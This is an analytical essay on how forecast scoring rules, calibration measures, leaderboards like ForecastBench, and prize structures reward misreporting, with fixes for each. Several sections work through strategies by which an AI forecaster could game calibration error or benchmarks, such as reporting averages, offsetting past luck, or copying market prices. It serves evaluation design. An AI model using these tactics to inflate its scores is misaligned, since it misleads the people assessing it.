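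When a question can close early, the weight of early forecasts depends on the outcome. GJ Open calculates a user's average daily score relative to the crowd and multiplies it by her participation rate, the share of possible days on which she had an active forecast. If the question is whether a minister will resign by December, the site stops counting days once the minister resigns. A forecast from the first two weeks then determines the whole score if the minister resigns after two weeks, but only a small part of it if the question runs for a year.

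Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time and no chance of happening later. The forecaster reports r for those two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% for the remaining fifty. If the event happens, her score is (1 − r)². If it doesn't, the early report counts for 2/52 of the year, and her score is (2/52) × r². The ratio of the weights is 26, so honest odds of 1 to 9 become reported odds of 26 to 9, or 74%. In general, if i is the early period's share of the question's full life, the best report is

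p / (p + (1 − p) × i)

Exaggerating the honest report of 10% to 74% improves the expected score from 0.081 to 0.026.

The paper also considers a 1% belief about an event that could happen only on the first day of a two-year question. It gives the best report as 99.86%, but the calculation mistakenly uses 1 instead of 0.01. The formula above gives 88%, which is still far above the 1% belief.

Few real events can happen only at the very start, but the same rule distorts forecasts of events that can happen at any time. Suppose a question stays open for up to 100 days and the event has a 0.1% chance of happening on each of them, or 10% in all. A forecast on a given day has a weight of one divided by the number of days the question eventually lasts. Averaging these weights over all the ways in which the event could still happen gives the following best reports:

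| Day | Belief that the event will still happen | Best report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 37% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 21% |
| 25 | 7.8% | 14% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The report that scores best starts far above the forecaster's belief and approaches it as the deadline gets closer. Sempere and Lawsen saw a broadly similar pattern in GJ Open's consensus on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before 23 April 2021. The probabilities looked too high at first and then fell faster than the passage of time seemed to justify. One question isn't enough to show that the scoring caused this, and they did not think the forecasters were exaggerating deliberately. They suggest that people may learn from misleading feedback, or that those who happen to exaggerate may rise to the top.

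The rule could also have affected research on how to combine forecasts. Forecasting teams often extremize their aggregates, moving them closer to 0% or 100%. If an event has a 60% chance of happening at the midpoint of a question and no chance afterwards, reporting 75% instead of 60% improves the expected score under the participation-weighted rule from 0.168 to 0.150. It would worsen an ordinary Brier score from 0.24 to 0.2625. A team that tuned its method on the weighted score might therefore extremize too much. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on published results is small.

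Good Judgment, the company behind GJ Open, said it already knew about the fault and had raised it during a forecasting tournament organized by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted against a correction. The company also said that its private platform for elite "superforecasters" used a proper scoring rule. GJ Open appears to have kept the old rule. Its FAQ, dated August 2023 and still on the site in December 2025, describes the same multiplication by participation rate, with no adjustment for a question's planned length.

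The fix is to set each day's weight in advance by dividing by the planned number of days, even if the question closes early. Each day then works like a separate small question with a fixed weight and a proper score. In the two-week example, the early report counts for 2/52 after either outcome, and the best report is 10%. A question that resolves early is worth less under this system. Metaculus scored questions this way in 2021 and added an explanation to its FAQ because many new users found it surprising.

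Scoring systems also need a rule for days without a forecast. GJ Open shows each user a plain Brier score averaged over only the days when they had an active forecast. Anyone who waits until the answer is nearly clear will get a better average, just like someone who skips uncertain questions. An evaluator can prevent this by filling in a fixed forecast for the earlier days. According to Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016), averaging over time rewards players for being right early and for as long as possible, but a last-minute prediction then has very little effect.

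### Dividing by a baseline's score

Meteorologists often report a skill score, which compares the forecaster with a simple baseline such as the historical frequency of rain. The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's, so 0 means no improvement over the baseline and 1 means perfect forecasts.

If the evaluator calculates this ratio separately for each question and then averages, the weights again depend on the outcome. With a baseline of 10%, the evaluator divides the forecaster's score by 0.9² = 0.81 if the event happens and by 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't. The same error therefore counts 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. If the forecaster also believes 10%, this weighting changes its odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 729, so it gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.14%.

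If the forecaster reports 0.14%, the expected average ratio is 0.12, so the expected skill score is about 0.88. An honest report would have a skill score of exactly zero, which is correct because the forecaster has no information beyond the baseline. For common events, the distortion pushes the report upward. If belief and baseline are both 90%, the best report is 99.86%.

Gneiting and Raftery report Allan Murphy's 1973 finding that the benefit of hedging under a skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, if the evaluator calculates one ratio for the whole set. The baseline's total score is then nearly constant, so dividing by it hardly changes the relative weights of the questions. Hedging can still improve a forecaster's expected score when there are only a few questions or when the evaluator calculates a separate ratio for each question.

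The evaluator can avoid this problem at any sample size by subtracting the baseline's score from the forecaster's on each question and adding up the differences. The baseline's score still depends on the outcome, but the forecaster's report doesn't affect it, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes. If readers want a percentage, the evaluator can divide the total by a number chosen before the questions resolve.

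### Looking only at what happened

An evaluator who scores only the events that happened, for example by checking who predicted a bank's collapse after it fails, gives events that didn't happen a weight of zero. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, the expected score is then p(1 − r)², where lower is better. For any p above zero, this is lowest at r = 100%. A forecaster who always predicts disaster will therefore get a perfect score, while one who correctly gave a 5% chance to each of a hundred banks, five of which collapsed, will get close to the worst possible score.

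Scoring forecasts only on disasters that happened rewards exaggerating the risk, a problem that Lerch and co-authors called the "forecaster's dilemma" in a 2017 paper. Collecting more disasters does not help, because exaggerated forecasts score better on those too. The evaluator needs to include comparable cases in which nothing happened.

Partial selection has a milder effect. Suppose events that happened are five times as likely to enter the question set as events that didn't. The forecast with the best expected score then multiplies the honest odds by five, so a 10% belief becomes 36%. Researchers can create this bias by testing AI systems on past events with questions written from old news articles. As Paleka and colleagues note, newspapers mostly report things that happened and rarely mention uninteresting things that, unsurprisingly, didn't.

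Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes/no questions in one such dataset. The dataset's creators had tried to balance it by modifying questions to change their answers. But many questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a street in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions are too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that the judgment is subjective.

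Questions that people asked in advance can also reveal their answers if the evaluator keeps only the ones that have resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A system that has the test date can infer the answer without forecasting. In one widely used dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

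Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the time of the test. An evaluator who cares mainly about disasters can still select high-risk cases, but has to choose them using information from before the outcome, such as a bank's published debts. Evaluators can also safely select on a condition if the question asks for the probability given that condition. GJ Open does this with its conditional questions, which it cancels if the condition isn't met.

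### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Even with fixed questions and weights, wrongly recorded outcomes move the best report away from the belief, as in the earlier example of a 0.1% risk. If the evaluator records the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, the best report is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

If 3% of outcomes are flipped at random, a forecaster that believes an event has a 1% chance should report 3.9%, while one that believes it has a 50% chance should still report 50%. Random errors like these pull the best report towards 50%.

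Real errors in recording outcomes may all go in one direction. An automated system that records "no" whenever it finds no news report will miss some events and rarely invent any. If it misses 10% of events and invents none, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting nine-tenths of the probability it believes, so 60% becomes 54%. GJ Open tells its users that they must take into account how likely the press is to report an event. That is sensible advice for forecasters, but anyone who uses their forecasts needs to know that the probabilities are for events that happen and are reported.

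For rare events, the evaluator can fix most of the problem by checking only the records marked "yes". If 1,000 questions each have a 1% chance of "yes" and 3% of the records contain random errors, about 39 will have a recorded "yes", and only about 10 of those will be correct. Checking those 39 by hand and correcting the mistakes lowers the best-scoring forecast from 3.9% to 0.97%. The evaluator should choose which records to check by the recorded answer, never by which forecaster it hurts. Otherwise a developer could have unfavourable mistakes corrected and leave the favourable ones alone.

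If the error rate e in the recorded outcomes is known, the evaluator can correct the Brier score for it. For a forecast probability r and a recorded outcome o of 0 or 1, the score equals r² − 2ro + o. Replacing o with (o − e)/(1 − 2e) makes the expected score the same as it would be with perfect records. With an error rate of 3%, a recorded "yes" counts as 1.032 and a recorded "no" as −0.032.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the error rate. If the evaluator assumes an error rate of 3% and the true rate is 1%, a forecaster that believes an event has a 1% chance should report zero. Checking the records is therefore safer when forecasts concern rare events.

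### How ForecastBench handles these problems

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half of them from prediction platforms and half generated automatically from data such as economic statistics. The evaluators average the scores on each half separately and give the two averages equal weight. AI systems join at different times, so the evaluators have to compare systems that answered different questions.

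Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that ForecastBench originally ranked systems by their ordinary Brier scores. It now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score on that question. For questions from prediction platforms, this estimate is generally the Brier score of the market price. For automatically generated questions, a statistical model estimates question difficulty and forecaster ability together, so a question counts as hard if forecasters who do well elsewhere do badly on it.

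Other researchers have tackled the same problem in different ways. *An IRT forecasting model* links proper scoring rules to item response theory, which test designers use to separate a question's difficulty from the ability of the person answering it. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus ranks models with a skill score that sets GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at zero.

*Beyond Brier* observes that subtracting the market's score does not change the ranking of systems that answered the same questions, because it shifts all their averages equally. When the questions differ, the ranking depends on how accurate the difficulty estimates are. In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

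Those figures come from an analysis of the benchmark's code and data in *The Copier Line* by a pseudonymous writer, Dominus (2026). Dominus also found that the adjustment is not entirely neutral. When the market's Brier score on a question is one unit higher, the average forecaster's score is only about two-thirds of a unit higher. A typical forecaster therefore compares better with the market on questions where the market is uncertain. If free to choose questions, such a forecaster would have an incentive to answer those and skip the near-certain ones, whereas a plain average creates the opposite incentive.

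ForecastBench prevents most of this selection by requiring a system to answer at least 95% of the questions and entering a forecast of 50% for the rest. Market prices have an average Brier score of about 0.077, so a system that would have matched the market but missed 5% of typical market questions would have an average about 0.009 worse, which is half the margin by which the superforecasters beat the market. An evaluator who uses this method should publish the number of missing answers, so that readers can tell whether a poor score is due to bad forecasts or an unreliable connection.

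In March 2026 ForecastBench began publishing its results as a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. For a single question, the square root of the Brier score is the absolute error, so the report with the best expected score is 0% or 100%. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance, the best report is very close to 70%. ForecastBench takes the square root after averaging over hundreds of questions, so the index ranks systems in the same order as the average Brier score. If it took the root for each question before averaging, it would rank systems by absolute error.

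The index is harder to compare over time because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of the current question pool to each adjusted score before taking the square root. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months of 2026 as the pool became harder, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects more generally that the comparison between superforecasters and AI is extrapolated, because the two groups answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but Bastani and colleagues had acknowledged the same limitation.

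Systems can also do well on ForecastBench by copying market prices. On its main leaderboard, the prompt for a market question can include the market price from about ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the best model on these questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. When a model has less information than the market, the price may be its best estimate, so copying it can maximize the model's expected score even under a strictly proper rule. The score is then a poor measure of the model's own forecasting ability.

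Leaving the price out of the prompt gives a better test of that ability. Dominus compared runs of the benchmark's own models on identical questions and found that including the price typically raised the Brier Index by about 16 points. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. It was 68.1 with the price, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Leaving out the price is not always enough, because a model with internet access can look it up. Paleka and colleagues warn that human forecasts may also be in a model's training data.

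Dominus therefore recommends publishing the copier's score next to the results. By this standard, 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions in August 2026 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and an AI system called Cassi came closest. Their results might have been significant if they had been the only two tested, and others had already singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis. Dominus used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the price in the prompts, so the standard was slightly higher than the score for copying.

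## Calibration error as a target

If an evaluator fixes the questions and their weights in advance, the Brier score rewards honest reports. Even then, a forecaster can lower its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, without learning anything about the events. ECE compares forecasts with outcomes group by group, and the forecaster's own reports determine which forecasts share a group, so it can reduce the error by changing its reports to regroup the forecasts.

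### Reporting the average

The easiest way to lower calibration error is to give every event the same probability. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the front-runners wins.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
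| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
| Five front-runners | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | −0.032 |

The second forecaster plainly knew more and does better on both proper scores. But her ECE is worse than the first forecaster's, which is zero whoever wins. One of her five reports of 10% came true, a frequency of 20%, and none of her reports of 0.5% did, so her ECE is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 0.0098. It would have been about 0.01 if an outsider had won, so no result could have made her look well calibrated.

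*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that, under ECE and the other standard calibration measures, a forecaster who replaces every report with the average of all its reports never gets a worse score, whatever the outcomes.

Merging bins can't increase ECE. Each bin contributes the absolute difference between the sum of its reports and its number of events, divided by the total number of forecasts. When bins merge, differences with opposite signs partly or fully cancel, and differences with the same sign add up. In the conclave, the front-runners' reports add up to 0.5 against one event, and the others' add up to 0.475 against none. The absolute differences are 0.5 and 0.475 in separate bins, but 0.025 in a shared bin.

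The problem also affects independent events. Suppose 1,000 events have different probabilities between one third and two thirds, and the evaluator groups only identical reports. Each honest report then forms its own group, where the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.48. Reporting 50% for everything gives an expected ECE of about 0.013. Even always reporting 55%, which is wrong on average, gives about 0.05, so that forecaster looks much better calibrated than the honest one.

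Wider bins reduce the difference but don't remove it (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*). If the probabilities of 1,000 events are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the evaluator uses ten equal bins, an honest forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.03, purely from luck within the bins, while a forecaster who always reports 50% has an expected ECE of about 0.01.

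The same trick would work on AI benchmarks that publish a calibration error next to accuracy. For example, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, asks models to state their confidence in each answer. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions correctly and always states 20% confidence, which tells users nothing about which answers to trust. Its calibration error is zero if all its answers share a bin. If the evaluator divides them into groups of 100, chance differences in accuracy between groups produce a root-mean-square error of about four percentage points. To choose the 20% figure, the developer needs only the model's overall accuracy, which an earlier run can supply.

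### Repairing past luck

A forecaster that sees outcomes as it goes has another way to lower its calibration error. Suppose it honestly reports a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 fair coin flips, and 45 land heads. The gap of five percentage points is ordinary bad luck, since the average gap after 100 flips is about four points. The forecaster then has to give probabilities for ten events that it knows will happen.

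Suppose an AI system forecasts a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coin flips, and 45 land heads. It then forecasts ten other events that it knows will happen. If it reports 100% for these events, its expected calibration error (ECE) over all 110 forecasts is 100/110 × 0.05, or about 0.045. If it reports 50% instead, its ECE falls to zero, because 55 of the 110 events it forecast at 50% happened. However, its average Brier score worsens from 0.227 to 0.25, because it reported 50% for ten events it knew would happen. If 55 of the coins had landed heads, it could have brought its ECE to zero by reporting 50% for ten events it knew would not happen.

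*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecaster that continually repairs its calibration by misreporting. The events come in threes: a fair coin flip, something that certainly won't happen and something that certainly will. The forecaster always reports 50% for the flip. After heads it reports 50% for the impossible event, and after tails it reports 50% for the certain one. Each group of three then contains exactly two reports of 50%, and exactly one of those two events happens, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated after every group.

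The method also works when no event is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a forecaster can make similar gains on any long series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 100%. Their proof concerns the smooth calibration error, which replaces hard bins with gradual weights. Each report gets a weight between −1 and 1, similar reports must get similar weights, and the measure is the largest weighted error that such weights can produce. An honest forecaster's total error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, but a forecaster who keeps correcting for past luck can hold the total far lower, to a power of the logarithm of that number.

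### Defining a truthful measure

A calibration measure is *truthful* if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. A measure that gives everyone zero is truthful but useless, so researchers add two conditions. *Completeness* means that a calibrated forecaster's average error shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows, and *soundness* means that a miscalibrated forecaster's average error does not.

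The Brier score is truthful but not complete. A forecaster that correctly gives fair coins a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 no matter how many coins it forecasts.

Haghtalab and colleagues checked the existing calibration measures in sequential prediction, where the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. They found that all the complete and sound ones were far from truthful. In some situations, the ECE of honest forecasts doesn't shrink as the series gets longer, while another strategy gets an ECE of zero. Under the smooth calibration error and several related measures, honest forecasts have only the error due to chance, but a strategic forecaster can again get zero.

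One proposed remedy is the subsampled smooth calibration error. The evaluator imagines flipping a coin for each forecast to decide whether it counts, computes the smooth calibration error on the forecasts that remain, and averages over all possible selections. The selection is random, so the forecaster can no longer determine which of its past errors it needs to offset.

In the example with 45 heads, the honest forecaster's reports of 50% exceed the number of heads by five in total, and the repair reduces this excess to zero. In a random half of the forecasts, the average absolute discrepancy is about 2.9 for the honest forecaster and 2.1 for the one who makes the repair, so misreporting still helps, but much less than it does over all the forecasts. This agrees with the proof by Haghtalab and colleagues that the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest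 that any strategy can achieve, however long the series, though they don't claim that honesty is exactly optimal.

### A truthful measure for batches

Hartline and colleagues achieved exact truthfulness in a simpler setting, where the forecaster submits a whole batch of yes/no forecasts before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, has four steps:

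1. Choose a cut between 0 and 100% at random, and divide the forecasts into those below the cut and the rest.
2. In each group, subtract the number of events from the sum of the reports, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the total number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible cuts.

Suppose the 100 made-up forecasts in the first section, which had an ECE of 0.08, were 50 forecasts of exactly 10%, 30 of 50% and 20 of 90%, and that the three groups had 6, 12 and 14 events respectively. The forecasts in each group add up to 5, 15 and 18 expected events, which differ from the actual numbers by −1, +3 and +4.

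| Position of the cut | Share of cuts | Difference below | Difference above | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between 10% and 50% | 40% | −1 | +7 | 50 |
| Between 50% and 90% | 40% | +2 | +4 | 20 |
| Anywhere else | 20% | all forecasts together: +6 | | 36 |

The weighted average of the last column is 35.2, and dividing by 100² gives 0.00352. If the forecaster had reported its average of 38% for every event, its ECE would have fallen from 0.08 to 0.06. Its two-bin error would have risen slightly, to 0.0036.

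The proof of truthfulness separates the forecaster's misreporting from its luck. Write r for a report, p for the true probability and y for the outcome. In any group of forecasts,

Σ(r − y) = Σ(r − p) + Σ(p − y)

The first sum on the right is fixed once the forecaster has reported. The second has an expected value of zero, and because the outcomes are independent, its variance is the sum of the individual variances. So:

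expected square = (Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p)

The last term, summed over the groups, is the same however the reports divide the forecasts. Regrouping therefore can't reduce the penalty due to luck, and honest reports bring the other term to zero.

The usual binned error lacks this property even if the evaluator squares the differences. It divides each squared difference by the number of forecasts in the bin, so for fair coins every bin adds the same expected noise, whether it holds ten forecasts or a thousand. A forecaster that spreads its reports over ten bins therefore expects ten times as much noise as one that uses a single bin, which gives it an incentive to use fewer bins. Hartline and colleagues show that dividing every bin's squared difference by the same number removes this incentive, and that the evaluator can use more than two bins as long as their boundaries don't depend on the outcomes.

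For calibrated forecasters and a batch drawn at random, the expected two-bin error equals the expected Brier score divided by the number of forecasts. Unlike ECE, the measure therefore favours informative forecasts. Of the two calibrated rain forecasters in the first section, one always reports 30% and the other reports 10% or 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, so their expected errors over 200 randomly chosen days are 0.00105 and 0.00045.

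This advantage can disappear if the forecaster knows what is in the batch. If the 200 days always include exactly 50 with a 90% chance of rain and 150 with a 10% chance, a forecaster who reports 30% every day has the same expected error as an honest one, 0.00045. To give the system a reason to report each probability honestly, the evaluator should draw the cases at random and have the system answer each one without seeing the others.

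The assumption that outcomes are independent is a more serious limit for forecasts of world events. Exactly one cardinal becomes pope, so the 100 outcomes in the conclave depend on each other. Reporting 1% for everyone has a two-bin error of zero, while the forecast with five front-runners has a positive error whoever wins. A perfectly truthful measure therefore still gives the better score to the uninformative forecast in the example used to show ECE's flaw. The evaluator can avoid this by treating each conclave as one question with 100 possible answers, but would then need many independent elections to measure calibration. Questions that share a cause, such as several that depend on the same election, raise the same problem, and it is less obvious how to combine them.

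### Confidence in the chosen answer

Questions with several possible answers create another way to misreport. Evaluators often check only the model's confidence in its top-ranked answer. Lu and colleagues show that a measure that is truthful for yes/no questions stops being truthful when applied to these confidences, because the model also chooses which answer to rank first.

Suppose a question has ten possible answers. A is correct with probability 50%, B with 40% and C with 10%. An honest model selects A with 50% confidence. Another model reports 10% for all ten answers, and the evaluator's tie-breaking rule selects C. Both confidences match the probability that the selected answer is correct, but the outcome of a 10% event varies less than that of a 50% event. Over n such questions, the expected error is 0.25/n for the honest model and 0.09/n for the other, so the second model looks better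 calibrated because its selected answer is less likely to be correct.

Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by n. The expected errors become 0.75/n for the honest model and 0.99/n for the other. In general, if the selected answer is correct with probability q and the model states q as its confidence, the corrected error is

(q(1 − q) + (1 − q)) / n = (1 − q²) / n

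A model that writes its own answers could get a perfect calibration error by writing nonsense with 0% confidence. Lu and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the measure, which is then lowest when the model selects the most likely answer. The term is at most 1/n, where n is the sample size, so it disappears in large samples and the measure still tests calibration. They also give a measure that checks the probability of every possible answer separately and needs no correction.

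They tested these measures on image classifiers using CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. One experiment followed 40 training runs of the same small network and compared versions saved at different stages. Before measuring calibration, they adjusted each version by temperature scaling, which tunes a single number to make all of the version's probabilities more or less extreme. The table shows the rank correlation between classification error and calibration error, so a positive number means more accurate versions also appeared better calibrated.

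| Measure | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE of the confidence | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Corrected confidence error | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Truthful error for every category | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With ordinary ECE, a developer could reverse the ranking of these versions by changing the number of bins. The measure that covers every category gave almost the same ranking at each number of bins tested, but the corrected confidence error was much less stable with five bins.

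However, agreement with accuracy is a questionable test of a calibration measure, because an inaccurate model can be perfectly calibrated. The truthful measures agree with accuracy here largely because they are nearly proportional to a proper score when models are already close to calibrated. An evaluator who only wants a stable ranking could use the Brier score. Lu and colleagues also warn that their ranking results may not hold for language models left poorly calibrated by later training, such as reinforcement learning.

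### Why sequential forecasts are harder

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that when outcomes arrive between forecasts, no calibration measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even if all the events are independent. They note that Dewasurendra separately reached related results under a stronger definition of truthfulness that also covers dependent events.

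The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster faces n fair coin flips followed by n events that are certain to happen. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every coin lands tails. An honest forecaster's record then contains n forecasts of a 50% chance of heads, with no heads, and n correct forecasts of 100%. The record looks badly miscalibrated even though every forecast was the true probability.

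The forecaster can instead continue to report 50% for the events that are certain to happen. Its record then has 2n reports of 50%, exactly half of them followed by an event, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If n is large enough, any complete and sound measure must give this record a lower error than the honest record. So a forecaster that reports honestly except after this rare run of tails has a lower expected error than one that is always honest.

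The full proof also covers measures that depend on the order of the entries. It starts with a long record from a calibrated source and replaces the entries one at a time with entries from a miscalibrated source. A complete and sound measure must give the final record a higher expected error, so at least one replacement must raise the expected error. At that point, after some history, the forecaster gets a lower expected error by reporting 50% for an event it knows will happen.

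The result doesn't contradict the proof that the two-bin measure is truthful, because that proof requires reports that don't depend on the outcomes. When forecasts come in sequence, the forecaster sees earlier outcomes and can choose later reports so that the misreporting term, Σ(r − p), cancels the luck term, Σ(p − y). If 100 fair coin flips give 45 heads, for example, the luck term is +5. Reporting 50% for ten events that are certain to happen then makes the misreporting term −5, and the two-bin error falls from 0.0021 to zero. So although the measure is perfectly truthful for batches, a forecaster can offset earlier luck in a sequence by misreporting, as it can with ECE.

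An evaluator can turn a sequence into a batch by collecting every forecast before revealing any outcome. This is simple for a classifier working through a test set but harder for forecasts of world events, because news about some questions arrives while others are still open.

The unavoidable gain from misreporting can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues prove only a lower bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of forecasts, because the opportunity to gain may arise only after an extremely rare sequence of outcomes. They also construct measures that are very close to truthful. One takes the smooth calibration error, subtracts an allowance for luck, sets any negative result to zero, and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. An honest forecaster's error from bad luck almost always stays within the allowance, so there is rarely any excess error to reduce by misreporting.

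But the allowance also lets real miscalibration go unpenalized. It can be set to 1 divided by the fourth root of the number of forecasts, which is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts and about 0.03 for a million. A smaller allowance is possible, but the guarantee then becomes useful only over a longer series of forecasts. For an ordinary evaluation with a few hundred questions, a proper score makes truthful forecasts exactly optimal in expectation and needs no allowance.

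### Calibration as a diagnostic

These results are a reason not to reward low calibration error, but the measurement is still useful. Unlike an average Brier score, calibration results show the direction of an error. In the made-up example, events with a forecast of 90% happened only 70% of the time, so the developer knows to lower the system's high forecasts. Lu and colleagues prove that making this correction, by replacing each report with the true frequency behind it, can't worsen the expected result under a truthful measure.

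Before drawing conclusions from an ECE, an evaluator should estimate how much of it could be due to chance. The evaluator can simulate outcomes many times, treating the system's reported probabilities as true, and calculate the ECE of each simulated record. For the 100 made-up forecasts, a perfectly calibrated system would have an average ECE of about 0.05, so more than half of the observed 0.08 could be noise. For the two-bin error, the average would be 0.0014, compared with the observed 0.0035.

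The evaluator should publish the system's Brier score alongside the ECE, as well as the Brier score of a constant forecast at the overall frequency. A system that reports the average will have an excellent ECE but no advantage over the constant forecast. In the conclave example, only the forecaster with five front-runners beats the constant forecast. If a system does well on calibration and on both proper scores, Paleka and colleagues recommend also reporting how much information it adds to other forecasts, measured for example by its profits on a prediction market.

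A developer may still want to include calibration in the reward, perhaps by adding a multiple of ECE to the Brier score, but this reintroduces the incentive to misreport. In the coin example, forecasting 50% for the ten certain events worsens the Brier score by 0.023 and improves ECE by 0.045, so misreporting improves the combined score whenever the weight on ECE is above one half. Smaller weights can reward milder distortions, since moving a forecast just across the edge of a bin may noticeably reduce ECE while barely worsening the Brier score. A safer way to improve calibration is to choose between versions by a proper score and then correct the chosen version's probabilities using separate data.

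## Bonuses, leaderboards and prizes

A strictly proper score rewards honesty as long as the forecaster's reward increases linearly with the score. Many rewards rise in steps instead, such as an employer's bonus for passing a set score or a contest's only prize for the best score. The forecaster then does best by reporting the probability most likely to win it the bonus or prize, which often differs from the probability it believes.

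### Bonuses for reaching a threshold

Suppose a company pays a bonus for a Brier score of 0.10 or less on a single question. The square root of 0.10 is 0.316, so a forecaster earns the bonus only if its report is within 31.6 percentage points of the outcome. If it estimates a probability of 60% and reports 60%, it scores either 0.16 or 0.36 and never earns the bonus. If it reports 68.4% or more, it earns the bonus whenever the event happens, which by its own estimate has a 60% chance. A report of 100% is as likely to earn the bonus as one of 68.4%, but it has a worse expected Brier score (0.40 instead of 0.247).

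Averaging over several questions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a forecaster gets a bonus for an average score of 0.21 or less on ten independent events, each with a 60% chance. If it honestly reports 60% for all ten, it needs at least eight of the events to happen, which has a probability of 17%. If it reports 70% instead, seven events are enough, and its chance of a bonus rises to 38%, even though its expected average score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25.

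A lenient threshold has the opposite effect. If the company pays the bonus for an average score of 0.25 or less, the honest forecaster misses it whenever five or fewer of the ten events happen, which has a probability of 37%. A forecaster that reports 50% for every event always scores exactly 0.25 and earns the bonus. Forecasters therefore gain from making their scores more variable when they expect to miss the threshold and steadier when they expect to meet it.

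The company can keep a fixed bonus and restore honesty by paying it with a probability of one minus the Brier score. A forecaster that believes an event is 60% likely then has a 76% chance of the bonus if it reports 60%, and a 60% chance if it reports 100%. Because the chance of the bonus falls linearly as the Brier score rises, the forecaster does best by reporting its belief. This also deals with Savage's worry about attitudes to money, since everyone prefers a higher chance of the same bonus, however they feel about risk. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) credits several earlier papers with using lotteries for this reason.

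### Winner takes all

In a contest, the score needed to win depends on the other entrants. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters predict one event and the one with the better Brier score wins the prize. One forecaster, here called Ana, believes the event has an 80% chance, and the other, Ben, believes it has a 90% chance.

If both report honestly, Ana's forecast is closer to the outcome only if the event doesn't happen, so she expects to win 20% of the time. If she reports 91% instead, her forecast is closer whenever the event happens, and she expects to win 80% of the time. Ben can respond by reporting an even higher number. If each knows what the other will do, they stop only when both report 100%, because neither can then gain by changing their forecast alone. A coin toss decides the prize. Anyone reading their forecasts would conclude the event is certain,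 although neither of them thinks so.

Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of rivalry in 2007. In their model, as Witkowski and colleagues describe it, two forecasters each care partly about a proper score and partly about beating the other. The more they care about rank, the more they typically want to report probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than their beliefs. Even a small prize for rank can distort a forecast. Suppose Ana believes an event is 80% likely. She receives $100 times one minus her Brier score, plus a bonus if she scores better than Ben, who reports 90%. Reporting 91% instead of 80% lowers her expected pay from the score by $1.21 but raises her chance of the bonus from 20% to 80%, so she gains on average if the bonus is more than about $2.

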